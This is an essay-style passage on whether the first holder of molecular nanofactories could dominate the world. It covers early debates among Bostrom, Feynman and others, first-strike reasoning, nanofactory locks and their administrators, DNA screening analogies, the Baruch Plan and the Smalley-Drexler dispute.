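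Gunpowder only partly supports Grant's argument. No country used it to conquer the whole world, but better weapons did help a few European countries conquer much of it, as Reynolds noted of the nineteenth century. Competition among those countries did little to protect the people they colonised.

Bostrom replied to Grant that a stronger nanopower could eliminate a weaker one and then easily repair all the damage it had suffered. Earlier wars, by contrast, could weaken the winner for decades. But repairs would not help a government whose people had died, so the argument applies best to damaged factories and machines. Bostrom added that he was predicting this outcome, not advocating it.

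Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997) also thought Grant's comparison failed, arguing that nanotechnology, unlike gunpowder, could completely subdue an enemy within days. He expected three or four nanopowers to be about as stable as the nuclear powers, depending on how well a first strike would work. If more than a hundred countries had the technology, he thought everyone would be doomed. This is a problem for plans to prevent domination by spreading the technology widely, because they would also increase the number of possible attackers.

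The best objection to Bostrom came from Carl Feynman, who questioned in *Goo prophylaxis* (1997) whether anyone could get far ahead in secret. A machine made of stiffer material can position atoms more precisely, which lets it build with still stiffer materials. He therefore expected progress in steps, from protein-like materials through tougher polymers and ceramics to diamond. Each step would be valuable and would take "thousands of genius-years" of work. By the time anyone had diamond weapons, other countries would have years of experience with weapons one step less advanced.

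Bostrom doubted that the steps would take so long. He noted that Drexler had already produced some designs and that better design software was coming. He added that the benefits of each step might help the leader reach the next one sooner, so that a small lead would grow. A superintelligent AI, if it came first, might do the design work almost at once. Carl Feynman replied, in a passage that Bostrom quoted, that the simplest self-copying device would probably need about a million bits of design information, roughly as much as a car, and people did not design a good car at their first attempt.

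This disagreement matters more to the outcome than the doubling arithmetic. If Carl Feynman was right, rivals would see the leader's earlier products and have time to respond, whereas in Bostrom's view a country that was slightly ahead one year could be far ahead soon afterwards. Neither could point to a working assembler, so both were estimating how hard the engineering would be.

### Whether one power would have to win

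Bostrom argued that even slow development would not preserve a world of several independent powers, because either they would negotiate a merger or the stronger would destroy the weaker. He said he would be wrong if the powers did not merge and either no power could be confident that it was the strongest, or the stronger powers had an absolute ethical objection to attacking.

He later used the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A conqueror could create a singleton, but it could also be a peaceful union that most people supported. In *The Future of Human Evolution* he argued that humanity might need a singleton to control its own evolution and avoid a long-term disaster.

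In the mailing-list argument, Bostrom preferred a coalition. On 5 September 1997, he proposed including everyone willing to cooperate, which he hoped would be most of the world, perhaps without some "rogue states and possibly China". The coalition would force the remaining countries either to cooperate or to give up their military power, and would prevent them from ever getting dangerous nanotechnology. It would not kill their populations. This is much better than conquest by one country, but the excluded countries would have little reason to see it as different, and some of them have nuclear weapons.

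Defence against runaway replicators does not by itself require a singleton. In *Goo prophylaxis:consensus* (1997), Bostrom first proposed that a defensive "immune system" would have to be global. After objections, he revised this to say that no sizable area could be left unprotected, which allowed several independent systems to share the work.

### Striking first under uncertainty

Bostrom also proposed as common ground that, ethics aside, a nanopower able to eliminate its competitors would benefit on balance from doing so. Peter McCluskey (1997) replied that this was true only if the attacker could reliably predict the result, because a failed strike might leave a powerful enemy with more reason to destroy the attacker.

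Uncertainty can both prevent and encourage an attack. Suppose a purely self-interested government values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and continued peace at s. Striking now is worth p, the probability that the strike succeeds. Waiting is worth (1 − q)s, where q is the probability that the rival strikes first and wins. The government attacks if p is greater than (1 − q)s. If it values peace at 0.9 and puts q at 5 per cent, it needs to be about 86 per cent sure of success before attacking. If it puts q at 50 per cent, it needs to be only 45 per cent sure.

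McCluskey's point is about p, which secret and untested weapons would lower, and Gubrud's is about q, which the same secrecy could raise. Treder saw both effects in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005), writing that uncertainty about an adversary could encourage caution but also pre-emptive strikes. He thought the overall situation would be highly unstable, partly because it would be nearly impossible to know how much a neighbour could soon produce.

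The lead an attacker needs also depends on the balance between attack and defence. Kosal adopts a measure from the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, R = Cₐ/C_d, the attacker's cost divided by the defender's. If R is 8, the attacker has to spend eight times as much as the defender. With equal technology and unlimited resources, it would need a lead of three doublings, or 45 minutes if each doubling takes fifteen minutes and nine days if each takes three days. If R is less than 1, even the weaker side might win by attacking.

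Phoenix expected attack to be much easier than defence, because there would be so many possible weapons and factories could make so many of them. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), he thought this might make it hard to rely on the kind of calculation that had deterred nuclear war. A country might destroy the technological base of a rival that was about to get nanofactories, or force it to accept extremely intrusive surveillance.

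If attack is that easy, the first holder is in danger too. Its rivals have a reason to strike before its factories work, and it has a reason to stop them from ever building their own. Its lead would then let it dominate them but would not make it safe, and it could use force out of fear even if it had no wish to rule anyone.

Rivals can strike early only if they know about the project. Phoenix thought a secret government programme might take as little as ten years and give no warning. It could hire competent but little-known scientists, so nobody would notice leading researchers disappearing from the journals. By 2014 he had reversed his earlier position and thought it safer for hobbyists and academics to develop the technology gradually in public, because this would make a large national lead less likely and give society time to adjust. But he did not expect them to build a full nanofactory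 soon, because it would need too much money and coordination, so a government could still take over the later stages.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical test is the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It did not attack the Soviet Union or take over the world. Bostrom noted in his exchange with Finney that the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, otherwise a pacifist, had favoured a pre-emptive strike. "It didn't happen," he wrote, adding that perhaps it would not happen next time either.

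Finney thought the United States had been right to hold back, despite the Cold War and the suffering of people under Soviet rule. If it had destroyed the Soviet Union, he argued, it would have become a feared tyrant and might then have suppressed protest at home and used the bomb against any other country that resisted. Bostrom was not convinced. He suggested that the world might have avoided a third world war by luck, and that an early Soviet defeat might have let the United States behave better for decades.

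The American nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a government with a powerful new weapon does not automatically use it to conquer its rivals. It also shows that a lead can be brief, since the Soviet Union caught up in four years. But it is only one case, and the United States had few bombs in those years and could not have disarmed the Soviet Union without killing huge numbers of people. A country with a mature nanofactory might be able to disarm its rivals with far fewer deaths. Its leaders would then have less reason to hold back, and could present the attack as a humane way to prevent a worse war.

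The monopoly is weaker evidence about less drastic uses of a lead. A government that would never destroy a rival might still threaten force to get better treaty terms or to stop another country's research.

### Later evidence from Russia and from CRN's scenarios

Kosal's study, written for a research programme at the US Naval Postgraduate School, looked at what the Russian government had done with nanotechnology. In 2007, President Vladimir Putin announced a programme worth 7 billion dollars, which Russian officials hoped would transform their weapons. Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister, argued in 2013 that Russia could benefit from being behind, because the United States would solve the early technical problems.

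Russian auditors reported that the state investment company, Rusnano, lost about 80 million dollars in 2012, and criticised its 450-million-dollar investment in a silicon factory that was not working. Kosal concluded that Russia could not turn its research into useful products and was not currently a threat. She also wrote that the predicted new class of weapons that could change the balance of power "remains to be realized".

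Her study supports scepticism that large budgets quickly produce military leads. It provides little evidence about a country with a working nanofactory, because she examined nanotechnology in general, mostly materials, electronics and sensors, and her report covers only Russia. She also found that governments may assume the worst about technology they cannot classify as offensive or defensive. This finding is more relevant, and it supports Gubrud's view that fear could start a race even when nobody is far ahead.

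The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Presidential Commission on Molecular Manufacturing Analysis* explores the same problem through fiction. It is one of a set of scenarios about how the technology might arrive, and is written as an American government report from August 2019, during an international struggle over nanotechnology.

In the story, a network of tiny Russian surveillance devices convinces many Americans that Russia is ahead. The CIA reports in 2015 that the Russian programme is mostly propaganda, but the Pentagon disagrees, and the controversial report does not settle the matter. Meanwhile, the American government stops most of its research for five years after a health scare, but private groups keep working. Hackers paid by Russia publish part of one company's design. The story ends as a private research group prepares an announcement that seems to be about a nanofactory.

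The scenario shows how a government could misjudge who was ahead, and that the first holder might not be a government. Planners can also test policies against it. A plan that assumes governments will lead the research, for example, would fail in this story. But the scenario cannot show that any of its events are likely, because its writers chose them. CRN said that the scenarios were not predictions and were most useful when readers compared several of them. This one also stops before anybody has a working nanofactory, so it offers no evidence about whether the first holder could dominate, or would want to.

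### Economic dominance without a war

A first holder might gain power over other countries without attacking them. Gubrud expected local production from local materials to replace much of world trade. Countries that relied on selling labour or raw materials would lose their income. Those that could not develop nanofactories themselves would depend on the leading powers for them, and he warned that "the price could be political as well." The major powers might compete for dependent client states, much as empires once competed for colonies.

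To show the scale of the disruption, Treder estimated the world steel industry at more than 700 billion dollars and annual semiconductor sales at more than 150 billion. China relied on more than 40 billion dollars a year of foreign investment, which might stop if other countries no longer bought its goods. He also worried that countries would have less reason to keep the peace if they did not need one another's trade. Trade is only a partial protection, since countries that traded heavily with one another fought the First World War. But losing it would remove one reason for restraint just as weapons became cheaper.

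The leader gains economic power over other countries only if it has nanofactories that they want and cannot get elsewhere. If every country had them, trade would collapse, but the leader would lose influence along with everyone else because each country would need the others less. The leader's economic power therefore depends on its monopoly, and would shrink as soon as a rival offered factories on easier terms. This gives the leader another reason to stop rivals from developing their own.

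A company could have the same kind of monopoly. Forrest had warned that the owners of the first factories might undercut almost every other producer. But by Phoenix's energy estimate, each kilogram of product would need about $14 of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. That is trivial for computers and medical devices, but ordinary steel costs only about a dollar a kilogram, so a nanofactory's product would have to replace many times its weight in steel to compete. The company would probably take over markets for expensive, lightweight goods first and need much cheaper energy before it could dominate heavy industry.

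Unlike a country, a company is subject to a government with police and an army. The government could tax the company, break it up or take its factories, and might declare the technology secret, as the United States did with atomic energy. A corporate monopoly could therefore become a national one. If the company grew rich enough before the government acted, it might gain influence over the government instead. Gubrud feared that wealth could concentrate among a few industrialists who no longer needed most people's labour, and that some of them might compete for absolute power.

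### Whether abundance would remove the motive

Drexler was more hopeful that several powers could coexist. In 1997 Bostrom reported that Drexler had told him he thought a stable situation with nanotechnology was possible. Drexler later argued that abundance would weaken the motive to seize everything, because a country could become enormously richer without taking anything from its rivals.

Suppose that two equal countries could each become 1,000 times richer by sharing the new resources peacefully. If one took everything, it would become 2,000 times richer. Peaceful growth would double its wealth about ten times, and conquest would add only one more doubling. If each doubling matters about equally to the country, it would be foolish to risk the gains from peaceful growth for one more doubling.

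This is a good argument against conquest for wealth, but not everything would become abundant. Gubrud expected cheap manufacturing to make the oceans, Antarctica and space worth exploiting, and he thought rivalry over them could divide even friendly democracies. He recommended that governments agree on how to divide such resources before anyone could use them, which could reduce this danger. Abundance would do less to prevent attacks motivated by fear. A government that is already rich may still attack if it believes its rival is about to gain the power to destroy it, and the factories that make both countries rich would also let each arm very quickly.

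## Whether the locks would hold and who would restrain the administrators

Reliable locks on nanofactories could calm a government that feared a surprise attack, even though abundance might not. If every nanofactory were unable to make weapons, nobody could use one to arm in secret, and governments would have less reason to strike first. CRN's restricted nanofactories would achieve this only if the locks held for as long as people used the machines, and only if the administrators did not use their control of the locks to rule everyone else.

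### How a small yearly risk adds up

A bank can survive an occasional theft, but a thief who stole one unrestricted nanofactory could use it to build more. In their chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic), Phoenix and Treder thought that someone could smuggle a "starter" nanofactory more easily than a stick of gum.

Suppose there is a fixed chance p each year that somebody gets an unrestricted factory and the authorities never recover it or its copies. The chance of at least one such leak within n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

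| Yearly chance of a leak | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

A lock with a 99 per cent chance of surviving any given year would probably fail within 70 years. To keep the risk of failure below 10 per cent over a century, the administrator would have to hold the yearly risk to about one in 950.

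The yearly chance of failure could change. If it started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth every year as engineers repaired flaws, the chance that the lock would ever fail would be only about 9.5 per cent. But attackers would improve too, partly by using computers and instruments made by nanofactories. The administrator would have to learn faster than the attackers, and it could learn only from attacks that failed or that it contained.

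The number of capable attackers matters more than the number of factories, since factories of the same model share the same flaws. If twenty groups each had a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking the locks in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed that year would be about 2 per cent. Some of these groups would probably be intelligence services. CRN expected the police to arrest anyone caught tampering, but the police would not arrest their own government's engineers.

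CRN's lock would rely on existing cryptography, and Phoenix and Treder noted that the same techniques would soon protect films and music from copying. But programmers defeated the protection on DVDs in 1999, about three years after the first discs went on sale. Attackers often get past such systems through mistakes in the device, stolen keys or help from insiders, even when the mathematics is sound. Bank cards have done better, but banks can absorb some fraud. A nanofactory's lock would have to stop everyone, including a dishonest employee with access to the administrator's signing key.

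### Whether anyone could contain a leak

A leak is permanent only if unlocked factories multiply faster than the authorities find them. As in epidemiology, let R be the average number of further factories that come from each unlocked one before the authorities destroy it. If R is below 1, a leak that starts with one factory ends after an average of 1/(1 − R) factories in total, including the first, or five if R is 0.8. If R stays above 1, the number can keep growing.

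R depends on people as well as on copying speed. An owner who fears being caught may make no copies, even if the machine could make one in half a day, while an owner who sells them could quickly supply a whole city. The authorities would therefore do best if few people wanted an unlocked factory, which was one of CRN's reasons for giving everyone a locked one.

The locks would be least effective if somebody published a way to defeat them, because millions of people would already own the hardware. The administrator could shut down the flawed model remotely, but it would have to do so before anyone used the flaw to build a factory with no lock. The shutdown would also deprive honest owners of machines they might need for medicine or clean water.

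The authorities could also lower R by searching harder. Phoenix and Treder wrote in 2008 that the ability to make weapons with molecular manufacturing would be easy to hide "in the absence of near-total surveillance". Even one suspected leak would therefore give the administrator a strong argument for watching everybody.

### DNA synthesisers and 3D printers

Governments have recently begun to require similar blocks on what existing machines can make. None of these machines can make a complete copy of itself, so they are only analogies, but they show how approval works in practice.

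Some companies make DNA to order, and a benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own. Companies screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and by checking who the customer is. In May 2025, a White House order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the existing American screening framework. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* criticised the White House order for leaving the framework's status uncertain.

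The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. The screeners will report suspicious orders directly to authorities such as the FBI.

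The rule for benchtop machines is similar to that of CRN's central library. A machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, although it may do limited work offline under verified conditions. CRN's strictest factory had no allowance for offline work.

An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis providers. The heads of several AI companies and leaders of American DNA manufacturers called for such legislation in an open letter, which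 FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced in June.

Companies have a commercial reason to want such a law. Gammack, who heads a DNA company that screens its orders, points out in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a provider that skips screening may win the business that a careful one turns away, and that one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work. National rules would help only partly. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, about 34 per cent of the world's DNA providers are in China, and a system can work 99.9 per cent of the time and still fail catastrophically.

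Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set two targets for 2030: more than 80 per cent of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These targets are sensible for DNA, where a missed order supplies one customer who still needs the skill to use it. They would be far too low for nanofactories, because one without locks could build more like it. A released pathogen can also copy itself, but it does not produce more unscreened synthesisers.

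In early 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York proposed requiring 3D printers sold in the state to block the printing of firearms and their parts. Legislators in Washington State and California introduced bills with the same aim. Gun parts are harder to screen for than dangerous DNA because a printer receives instructions for moving a nozzle, and a gun part can have much the same shape as a harmless bracket or tube. Many printers also run on software that their owners can read and change. Some hobbyists use them to print parts for more printers, which is the closest any household machine has come to the nanofactory problem.

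CRN's lock would have two advantages over these systems. It would be in place before anyone sold the first factory, whereas legislators are trying to add restrictions to machines people already own. It would also accept only permitted designs, while DNA screeners mostly look for known dangers, a method Gammack warns becomes less reliable as AI produces sequences unlike anything in nature. A nanofactory would reject even an unfamiliar weapon unless somebody had approved it. But every harmless new design would need approval too, which would give the administrator far more power than a DNA screener has.

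### What the lock would let an administrator do

Phoenix and Treder presented each part of their lock as a safety feature, but a hostile administrator could use every part as a means of control.

| Feature | What it could do to a user | What it could do to a state |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of designs | Refuse a radio, a medicine or a rival company's product | Withhold water or power equipment until the government changes its policy |
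| Tracking and status reports | Show what each household makes and where its products go | Reveal a country's industrial capacity and military preparations |
| Remote shutdown | Punish somebody without a trial | Halt production across the country, including spare parts |
| Different rules in different places | Deny people in one region what their neighbours may make | Impose sanctions, or enforce a friendly government's censorship |
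| Exemption from the rules | Equip the administrator's police with weapons that nobody else can make | Build an arsenal that no member state may match |

The first four powers would be most dangerous once people had come to depend on nanofactories. A country that still had ordinary factories could survive a shutdown, much as countries survive trade sanctions, but one that had closed them might have no other way to make what it needed. The rule that a disconnected factory must destroy its own ability to work would make this worse, because somebody without the administrator's keys could ruin a country's industry by cutting its communications.

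An exemption that let some factories make weapons would do the most to turn control of production into domination. An army can resist an administrator that only refuses permissions, but perhaps not one that can also make advanced weapons in unlimited numbers. CRN's design left room for exemptions. Phoenix and Treder wanted additional regulation "to preserve the interests of existing commercial and military institutions", and armies would surely ask for factories that made weapons.

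Less dramatic abuse is more likely. An established manufacturer whose experts helped write the safety tests could make them expensive for a new competitor to pass. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, among the challenges for DNA screening policy. She also suggests that conditions on access to the American market could spread screening around the world without a treaty. A country with a large enough market could impose its nanofactory rules in the same way on countries that had no part in writing them.

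### The warnings from CRN and Drexler

CRN's founders understood that their remedy could become oppressive. Treder and Phoenix suggested that international regulation might be necessary, but in the same abstract they listed "worldwide oppressive governance" among the dangers of molecular manufacturing. In *A Time to Prepare* (2005), Treder warned of abusive restrictions and of threats to civil liberties from "constant intrusive surveillance". He wrote that for a million dollars a factory could build enough networked cameras for governments to watch everyone's every move.

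That figure assumes extremely small cameras. In their 2008 chapter, Phoenix and Treder gave a revised energy estimate of about 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. At that rate, a million dollars of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour would make about 50 tonnes of product, or 7.7 milligrams for each of the 6.5 billion people alive in 2005. The cameras would also need power and a network. But a large government could easily afford it even if the true cost were a thousand times higher. Snodin (2021), in *Nanotechnology*, still listed "ultra-powerful surveillance" among the possible results of mature nanotechnology.

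Nanotechnology Now's *Risks and Benefits of Molecular Manufacturing* describes how repression could grow without anyone planning it. Governments and businesses restrict the technology, partly to keep goods artificially scarce. A black market then supplies both ordinary citizens and criminals. The authorities start to lose military control and respond with further repression. If the new restrictions increase demand for illegal factories, the cycle repeats.

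Phoenix and Treder gave their fullest warning in a 2008 chapter. They thought global governance could fail in two opposite ways. It could cause stagnation or oppression, for example if an arms-control body restricted access to space so tightly that nobody could settle there. Badly planned restrictions could also provoke a backlash, which would be worse because few people would have experience dealing with hostile uses of the technology. They ranked global war and domination by governments with nanofactories well above the other risks they examined, and warned that attempts to prevent one could lead to the other.

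They called the chance of at least one of these happening before 2100 high, but they did not calculate it, and it depends on whether molecular manufacturing arrives at all. They had spent years promoting an international administration, yet in this chapter they wrote that nobody could know in advance whether a dictatorial regime would choose genocide to keep itself secure, and that permanent, "humane" subjugation would also count as a terminal catastrophe.

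Drexler had explained this fear in *Engines of Creation* in 1986. Even brutal states have needed people as workers, soldiers and officials, which has given rulers some reason to keep them alive and people some power to resist. A state whose machines did all this work would no longer need its people. It could control them in great detail, or kill them without weakening itself.

Phoenix and Treder made a milder version of the same argument in 2008. If nanofactories and robots replaced most jobs quickly, many people might become economically unnecessary, which would make them easier to oppress. Remotely operated robots could also occupy territory without risk to human soldiers. A regime with such robots would not have to worry about its troops refusing to fire on a crowd.

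Countries with large oil revenues provide some evidence on this question. Their governments can pay for an army and police without taxing most citizens, and many are authoritarian. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that restraints on government can survive citizens' loss of economic bargaining power if the restraints are strong beforehand. Every government so far has needed human soldiers, so no country's experience shows whether the restraints would also survive without that need.

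The history of totalitarian government is only partly reassuring. In Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Killing inside the Soviet Union fell greatly after Stalin died, and the Chinese resumed relatively normal lives after Mao. But Caplan was writing about the possibility of a stable totalitarian world order, which would lack some of the pressures those regimes faced. Its subjects would have no richer or freer country to compare their lives with or escape to.

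### What states refused in 1946 and later accepted

Governments have already considered giving an international body control of a dangerous technology. In March 1946, a group of American officials and advisers under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to plants that made bomb material, and leave safer activities to individual countries under licence. Phoenix and Treder later made a similar distinction between nanofactories and most of their products.

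Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

The Soviet Union wanted atomic bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first. It also objected to losing its veto and to inspectors with wide powers on its territory, and it expected the Americans and their allies to outvote it. In December, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. Soviet scientists were already working on their own bomb.

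CRN's proposal had better timing, because it asked states to agree before any of them had a nanofactory to give up. That would avoid the dispute over who should disarm first, but it would not settle who controlled the votes. The administrator could also shut down civilian production in a member state from a distance, which Baruch's authority could not have done.

States later accepted a weaker system for nuclear energy. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the agency's inspectors check that none of it goes into bombs. They still own and run their reactors. If the agency finds a violation, it can report the country to the Security Council but cannot shut down the country's facilities.

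The system has had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while under inspection, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. Inspectors with limited powers can therefore be useful even when they cannot prevent every violation.

Phoenix and Treder called the agency perhaps the closest present-day analogy to arms control for molecular manufacturing. The comparison is weakest for leakage. Another chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, on nuclear terrorism, reports the criticism that the Non-Proliferation Treaty deals with states and fails to address dangers from other groups. Inspectors visit reactors and fuel plants, but a search for illegal nanofactories might have to include people's homes. The agency aims to detect the diversion of enough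 weapons-ready material for a bomb within about a month. In that time, a hidden nanofactory could make as many copies of itself as its owner's energy supply allowed.

The treaty also let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their weapons. Other countries accepted the exemption partly because these powers deterred one another and because nuclear weapons are of little use for day-to-day governing. An administrator with the only exempt nanofactories would have no comparable power to deter it and could make weapons suited to policing as well as war.

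### Dividing the keys

Engineers can divide a signing key so that nobody can approve a design alone. The organisation that maintains the Internet's address system requires at least three of seven trusted volunteers to be present when it uses its most important key. A nanofactory could likewise require approval from three of five separate holders.

Suppose each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. If one holder could approve designs alone, there would be a 10 per cent chance of it approving an unlocked factory for itself or its friends. If three of the five had to agree, the chance would fall to about 0.9 per cent, and if all five had to agree, it would fall to one in 100,000. However, if each holder also had a 10 per cent chance of blocking a good design for selfish reasons, requiring all five to agree would stop 41 per cent of good designs, compared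 with 0.9 per cent under the three-out-of-five rule.

The result depends on the key holders being truly independent, since five governments in the same alliance might act as one. The keys would therefore be safer with rivals. Phoenix's companies and volunteers could also hold some, which would give them power they lacked in CRN's design. The rules for shutdown could differ from those for approval. For instance, two holders might be able to stop a dangerous model for a couple of days, while a longer shutdown would require approval from a court or nearly all the holders.

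Having several independent administrators would also protect users. If one refused to approve a printing press, a user could switch to a factory controlled by another. But any of them could cause a leak. If five administrators each had a 1 per cent yearly chance of failure, the chance of at least one failing would be 4.9 per cent a year and about 92 per cent over 50 years. They might also compete for customers by approving designs too readily, which is Gammack's complaint about DNA companies that do not screen. One compromise would be to require joint approval for fabricators, weapons and other exceptional dangers, and let any administrator approve the rest.

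Open inspection would make secret abuse harder. Some web browsers reject a website's security certificate unless its issuer has recorded it in a public log. Nanofactories could similarly reject any design whose approval was not in a public log. If a design was too dangerous to publish, the log could show only that it had been approved and who had signed the approval. Outsiders would then know if the administrator had approved something for its own use, although they might not know what it was.

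Openness can help attackers. For DNA orders, Monrad and colleagues want "strategic ambiguity", meaning that bad actors should not be able to tell which providers might let an order through. Publishing the administrator's test results in full would give attackers the kind of information this ambiguity is meant to withhold. Inspectors from rival countries could see the results in confidence instead, but the public would then have to trust the inspectors.

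In 2008, Phoenix and Treder also suggested a research organisation that would develop defences and give its work to everyone. This could reduce a country's dependence on the administrator, since the country could protect itself without its own weapons programme. If attack turned out to be far easier than defence, the organisation would help much less, and Phoenix and Treder expected a strong temptation to keep power concentrated.

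A complete ban on exempting military production from the locks would be the most important restraint and the hardest to maintain. The administrator might need superior weapons to deal with a country that had an unlocked factory, and it could use the same weapons to coerce a country that had obeyed the rules. Engineers would also need some unlocked machines to develop new factories. States could limit the danger by confining such machines to a few jointly run sites, keeping their own armed forces, and requiring rival states to approve every batch of weapons. They would then rely on a balance of power between governments, as they do now.

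### Whether stronger locks require stronger administrators

A lock has to resist the factory's owner, but it need not give anyone else wide discretion over what the owner does. Phoenix and Treder's simplest factory, with a permanent library of designs, would need no tracking, remote shutdown or permission for each build. Its owner could keep making water filters even if the administrator disliked the owner's politics, but nobody could add new designs or disable a flawed model.

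Phoenix and Treder's 2008 chapter contains a more promising idea, in which home users would have machines that only assembled ready-made blocks, each about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Nanofactories elsewhere would make the blocks and leave out especially dangerous functions. In the 2003 design, every household had a complete nanofactory with software that prevented it from building certain things. They expected assembling blocks to be much faster than making them and to use less energy, so users would lose little convenience.

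A thief who defeated the controls on a block assembler would find no fabricator inside it. Somebody would still have to choose the blocks carefully, as in the 2003 design, but the administrator would have much less reason to monitor every household. Owners could store blocks for emergencies and buy them from competing suppliers, which would make a sudden shutdown less effective.

The authorities could then concentrate on the factories that made the blocks. There might be hundreds or thousands of these instead of hundreds of millions, and governments could open them to inspectors, much as they already do with nuclear plants. This would protect households from the administrator better than CRN's original plan. It would do less for a country without block factories, because that country would have to import blocks from governments or companies that could refuse to sell.

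## Whether molecular manufacturing can be built, and how soon

Nobody has built a fabricator, and even a household machine that only assembled ready-made blocks would depend on factories full of them. If the chemistry cannot work, there will be no fabricators to lock, inspect or ban. If it can, regulators face Howard's dilemma about when to write the rules, since rules written many decades early would be guesswork and those written after the first clear sign of success might come too late.

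In *CRN at Five Years Old*, Treder (2008) conceded that CRN's other positions might be of only academic interest for a long time unless it could show that molecular manufacturing was an urgent matter.

Several critics think the most anyone will build is something like a machine that makes two or three materials inside a refrigerated laboratory instrument. Such a machine would be much easier to control than Phoenix's tabletop factory.

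### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, the family of hollow carbon molecules. He set out his objections in a 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, whose subheading states that Drexler's nanometre-scale robots would "never" arrive.

In a chemical reaction, several neighbouring atoms move at once. Smalley thought an assembler would need a separate finger to control each of them. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to all fit in a space about a nanometre wide. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not detach at the right spot.

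Drexler replied in an open letter, which Chemical & Engineering News printed with three more letters in December 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the letters. Drexler wrote that his designs had never included such fingers. In his designs, a tool would hold a whole reactive molecule, whose internal bonds would keep its atoms in place.

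An illustration printed with the letters shows how a tool could release the carbon it carries. The tool holds the carbon at the end of a reactive molecule and moves it into a strained double bond on the workpiece, where it reacts without crossing an energy barrier. A double bond still joins the carbon to the tool. Twisting the tool by 90 degrees breaks one half of this bond, and pulling breaks the other. The carbon stays on the workpiece as long as it is bound more strongly there than to the tool.

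Smalley's second argument started from Drexler's comparison of assemblers to enzymes and ribosomes. He agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said they work only in water and so cannot make anything unstable in water. Living things do not make steel, aluminium or crystals of silicon. Smalley asked whether Drexler had a way to do equally precise chemistry without water, since chemists had failed to find one for centuries.

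Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Its positioning devices would replace the liquid and keep molecules apart until the right moment, preventing most unwanted reactions. Nearby groups of atoms could imitate the useful effects of a solvent. He claimed that, with well-chosen ingredients, a device could perform about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer's switches operate.

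Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the intended reaction requires many atoms to move in just the right way. He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

Drexler won the argument with Smalley about fingers. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who works with scanning probe microscopes, doubts much of Drexler's programme, but in a 2011 interview quoted by GiveWell he said Smalley had misunderstood key parts of it. According to Moriarty, mechanical force alone has been shown to drive chemistry on single atoms.

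Smalley's point about the short list is harder to answer, because only experiments can show how many reactions work and how often they fail. A factory that made mostly diamond might need few reactions, but Drexler's letter also promised metals, semiconductors and a wide range of complex products. Moriarty thought Drexler had chosen his example materials cleverly and saw no reason to assume that the method would extend to nearly everything else.

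Both men also had policy reasons for their positions. Smalley feared that talk of runaway robots would make nanotechnology lose public support. Drexler thought that calling the technology impossible would leave the United States behind, and compared failing to develop it to unilateral disarmament.

### The official reviews of 2004 and 2006

The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), written with the Royal Academy of Engineering, dismissed the idea. An annex stated that most scientists believed a mechanical self-copying robot to be impossible. It repeated the objections about fingers and cited the chemist George Whitesides, who doubted that such a machine could manage the energy its reactions would absorb and release. It also argued that constant bombardment by surrounding molecules would make the machine's movements inaccurate.

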